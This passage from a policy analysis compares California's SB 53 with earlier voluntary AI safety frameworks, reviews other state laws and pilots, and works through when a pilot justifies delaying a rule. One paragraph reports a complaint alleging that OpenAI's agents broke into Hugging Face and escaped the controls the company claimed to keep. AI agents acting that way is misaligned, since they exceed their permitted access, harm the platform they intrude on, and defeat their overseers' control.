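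California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but justifies the law because not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The table separates the existing voluntary practice from the gaps the law was meant to fill, using accounts of the law by the firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and by *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

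| Subject | Before the law | What the law added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one by choice and could withdraw it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Reports on new models | Several developers published them | A duty to publish, which existing reports can satisfy |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Companies chose whether to tell anyone | Regular summaries of risk assessments for the state, normally every three months |
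| False statements | Only general laws applied | A specific ban on materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| Serious incidents | Companies chose what to disclose | A duty to report them to the state |

The first two rows mostly turn existing practice into a duty. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the company's new legal document as largely an evolution of what it had done for years. Anthropic's main argument for the law is that a developer can no longer quietly abandon its commitments when competition increases. That is a real change, but it would be visible only when a company was tempted to abandon them. The last three rows are new duties that give the state information volunteers could keep to themselves.

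The law reaches few companies that had not volunteered. It exempts smaller developers, so a small company with a capable model still does not have to publish anything. Most large developers already had a framework, so the law largely binds early adopters to their own promises.

Publishing a framework, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it, also doesn't ensure that its safeguards work. In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such experiments, but missed signs that its agents had escaped. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. The complaint's title page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition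 and public nuisance, so a state may rely on more than its AI law when something goes wrong.

Bui and Kapon's study of pollution suggests another limit. Factories responded to filing fees and to penalties for failing to report, but they changed only their releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If the same holds for AI, legal duties will most affect things an official can check from outside, such as whether a framework exists, and least affect how carefully staff watch an experiment.

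New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law, which also takes effect in 2027, goes further by requiring outside checks on large developers.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with bills that failed and finds that the modest bills, which mirror what the industry already does, became law, while the most demanding ones did not. California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Lawmakers in both California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement.

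Voluntary practice therefore seems to make a law easier to pass, but may also limit what the law can require. The limit isn't absolute, because legislators did not simply copy what a leading company offered them. Illinois kept the outside checks, and every bill and scheme that CSIS examined, except Anthropic's own proposal, included security measures.

### Whether pilots delay binding rules

Critics argue that voluntary schemes let governments put off binding rules while appearing to act. Events in Australia and the United States fit this criticism. Australia began testing its AI principles with companies in 2019, and in 2025 it dropped its plan for ten mandatory AI guardrails. In the United States, the White House considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, as CSIS describes.

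Neither case shows that the voluntary scheme caused the retreat. The American government already opposed heavy regulation and might have done nothing without a voluntary option. A pilot also does not rule out a later law. The EU tested its assessment list in 2019 and enacted the AI Act in 2024.

The usual reply is that trials make rules workable. Australia's pilot of the impact assessment for public servants gives this some support. Staff from 21 agencies volunteered to try it in late 2024. Those who reached the legal review had serious trouble completing it, because their lawyers wanted a clearer question and usually needed several weeks to give advice. The Digital Transformation Agency committed to fixing that section and clarifying the questions on risk. If it had imposed the draft on every agency at once, all of them would have had the same problems.

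But the pilot tested easy cases far more than hard ones. Most participants chose low-risk uses of AI, so many assessments ended after the first three of 11 sections. Participants also reported that urgent work took staff away from the pilot, which wasn't compulsory. The agencies themselves wanted clearer requirements and were reluctant to put resources into complex AI projects without them. A voluntary trial may therefore leave out the cases that most need a rule.

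In California, delaying legislation gave the state time to consult experts. When the governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it lacked a basis in empirical analysis of AI systems. He then convened an expert group, which reported in June 2025, and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 presents the new bill as a response to that report. The governor signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Supporters of the delay can point out that companies were able to follow the law from the first day, though critics can answer that this was easy because it required so little. Since SB 1047 never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have been unworkable.

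A rough calculation shows when a pilot is worth the delay. Suppose an untested rule on bias tests would work at half the companies it covers, and a pilot would raise that to nine in ten. Over five years, passing the untested rule immediately would give an average of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years of working practice per company. Waiting one year for the pilot would give 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 years, but waiting three years would give only 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. On these assumptions, the pilot is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 2.2 years.

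This assumes that nobody can correct the untested rule. If the government passes it at once, learns from the first year and fixes it, the result is 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1 years, the best of all. Waiting for a pilot therefore makes most sense when a rule is hard to amend, or when a bad version would do serious harm in the meantime. A guideline that a supervisor can revise in a few months needs much less testing beforehand than an Act of Parliament.

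Organisers can also avoid much of the delay by deciding whether to have a rule before they test how to write it, roughly as happened with the minerals guidance. The regulator would announce the duty and its starting date, then run the pilot before that date. If Larkfield knows it must keep dated test records from January 2029 whatever the pilot finds, it gains nothing by dragging out the trial and has a good reason to say early which parts of the draft don't work.
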